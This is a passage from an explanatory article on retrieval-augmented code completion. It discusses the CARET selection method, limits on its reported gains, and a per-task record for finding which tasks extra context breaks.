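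When the candidates agree only moderately, CARET checks which one makes the code after the cursor more probable. In one case, the most common completion was `get_by_id(1)`, but the next lines used `order1.id`, so CARET chose the correct `get_by_id(order1.id)`. Compared with a single completion, CARET raised exact matches by an average of 10.8 points across six models of up to 7 billion parameters.

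Most of that gain probably comes from drawing and selecting among many completions. Always choosing the better of the two prompts for each task would add at most 6.0 points. Even that figure is generous because it counts a task as solved if any of ten samples is right, so using both prompts gives the model twenty tries. Comparing this result with twenty samples from one prompt would isolate the benefit of choosing between prompts. The method is also designed for single lines of code, where correct answers tend to be identical. Correct functions can look very different from each other, which makes agreement harder to measure.

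*RCL* (2026) proposes, for company codebases, checking whether the retrieved material is sufficient before the model writes code, and searching again if it isn't. This check could catch a missing function description, but not the errors that Li, Chen and colleagues saw when every description was present.

### Decisions from a per-task record

A record with one row per task and the number of passes under each condition is more useful than any of these averages. Suppose four tasks give the following results out of 20 attempts:

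| Task | API information only | API information, file code | File code, API information | API information, neutral text | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 6 | 17 | 7 | Distance |
| B | 18 | 6 | 7 | 17 | Competing content |
| C | 18 | 6 | 7 | 7 | Length |
| D | 10 | 8 | 11 | 9 | None detectable |

The developer can fix task A just by moving the API information next to the request. Task B needs a filter that removes the confusing code from the file, task C needs a shorter prompt, and task D needs no change. Real tasks will not always fit one row. If a task recovers with either reordering or neutral text, the file's code may do harm only when the API information is far from the request.

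The record should also include each failed program's type of error. *Context-Augmented Code Generation Using Programming Knowledge Graphs* (2026) recommends reporting how retrieval changes the types of failure, because two systems with similar pass rates can fail in different ways. For example, an indentation error requires a formatting check before the program runs, while a call to an outdated function requires a better index.

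If the lost tasks share a visible feature, such as a folder or a type of request, the developer can turn off retrieval for tasks with that feature. The rule needs testing on tasks that were not used to find it, because a search through enough features will always find one that the lost tasks share by chance. If they share no feature, the developer has to accept or reject retrieval for all tasks, depending on how much worse it is to break a working case than to leave a failing one unsolved. In the example with 25 gains and 15 losses, retrieval is worthwhile as long as a loss is less than about 1.7 times (25/15) as bad as a gain is good.

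Each new model needs its own record of which tasks context breaks. The results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that a new model's average may hardly differ from the old one's while context breaks almost entirely different tasks.
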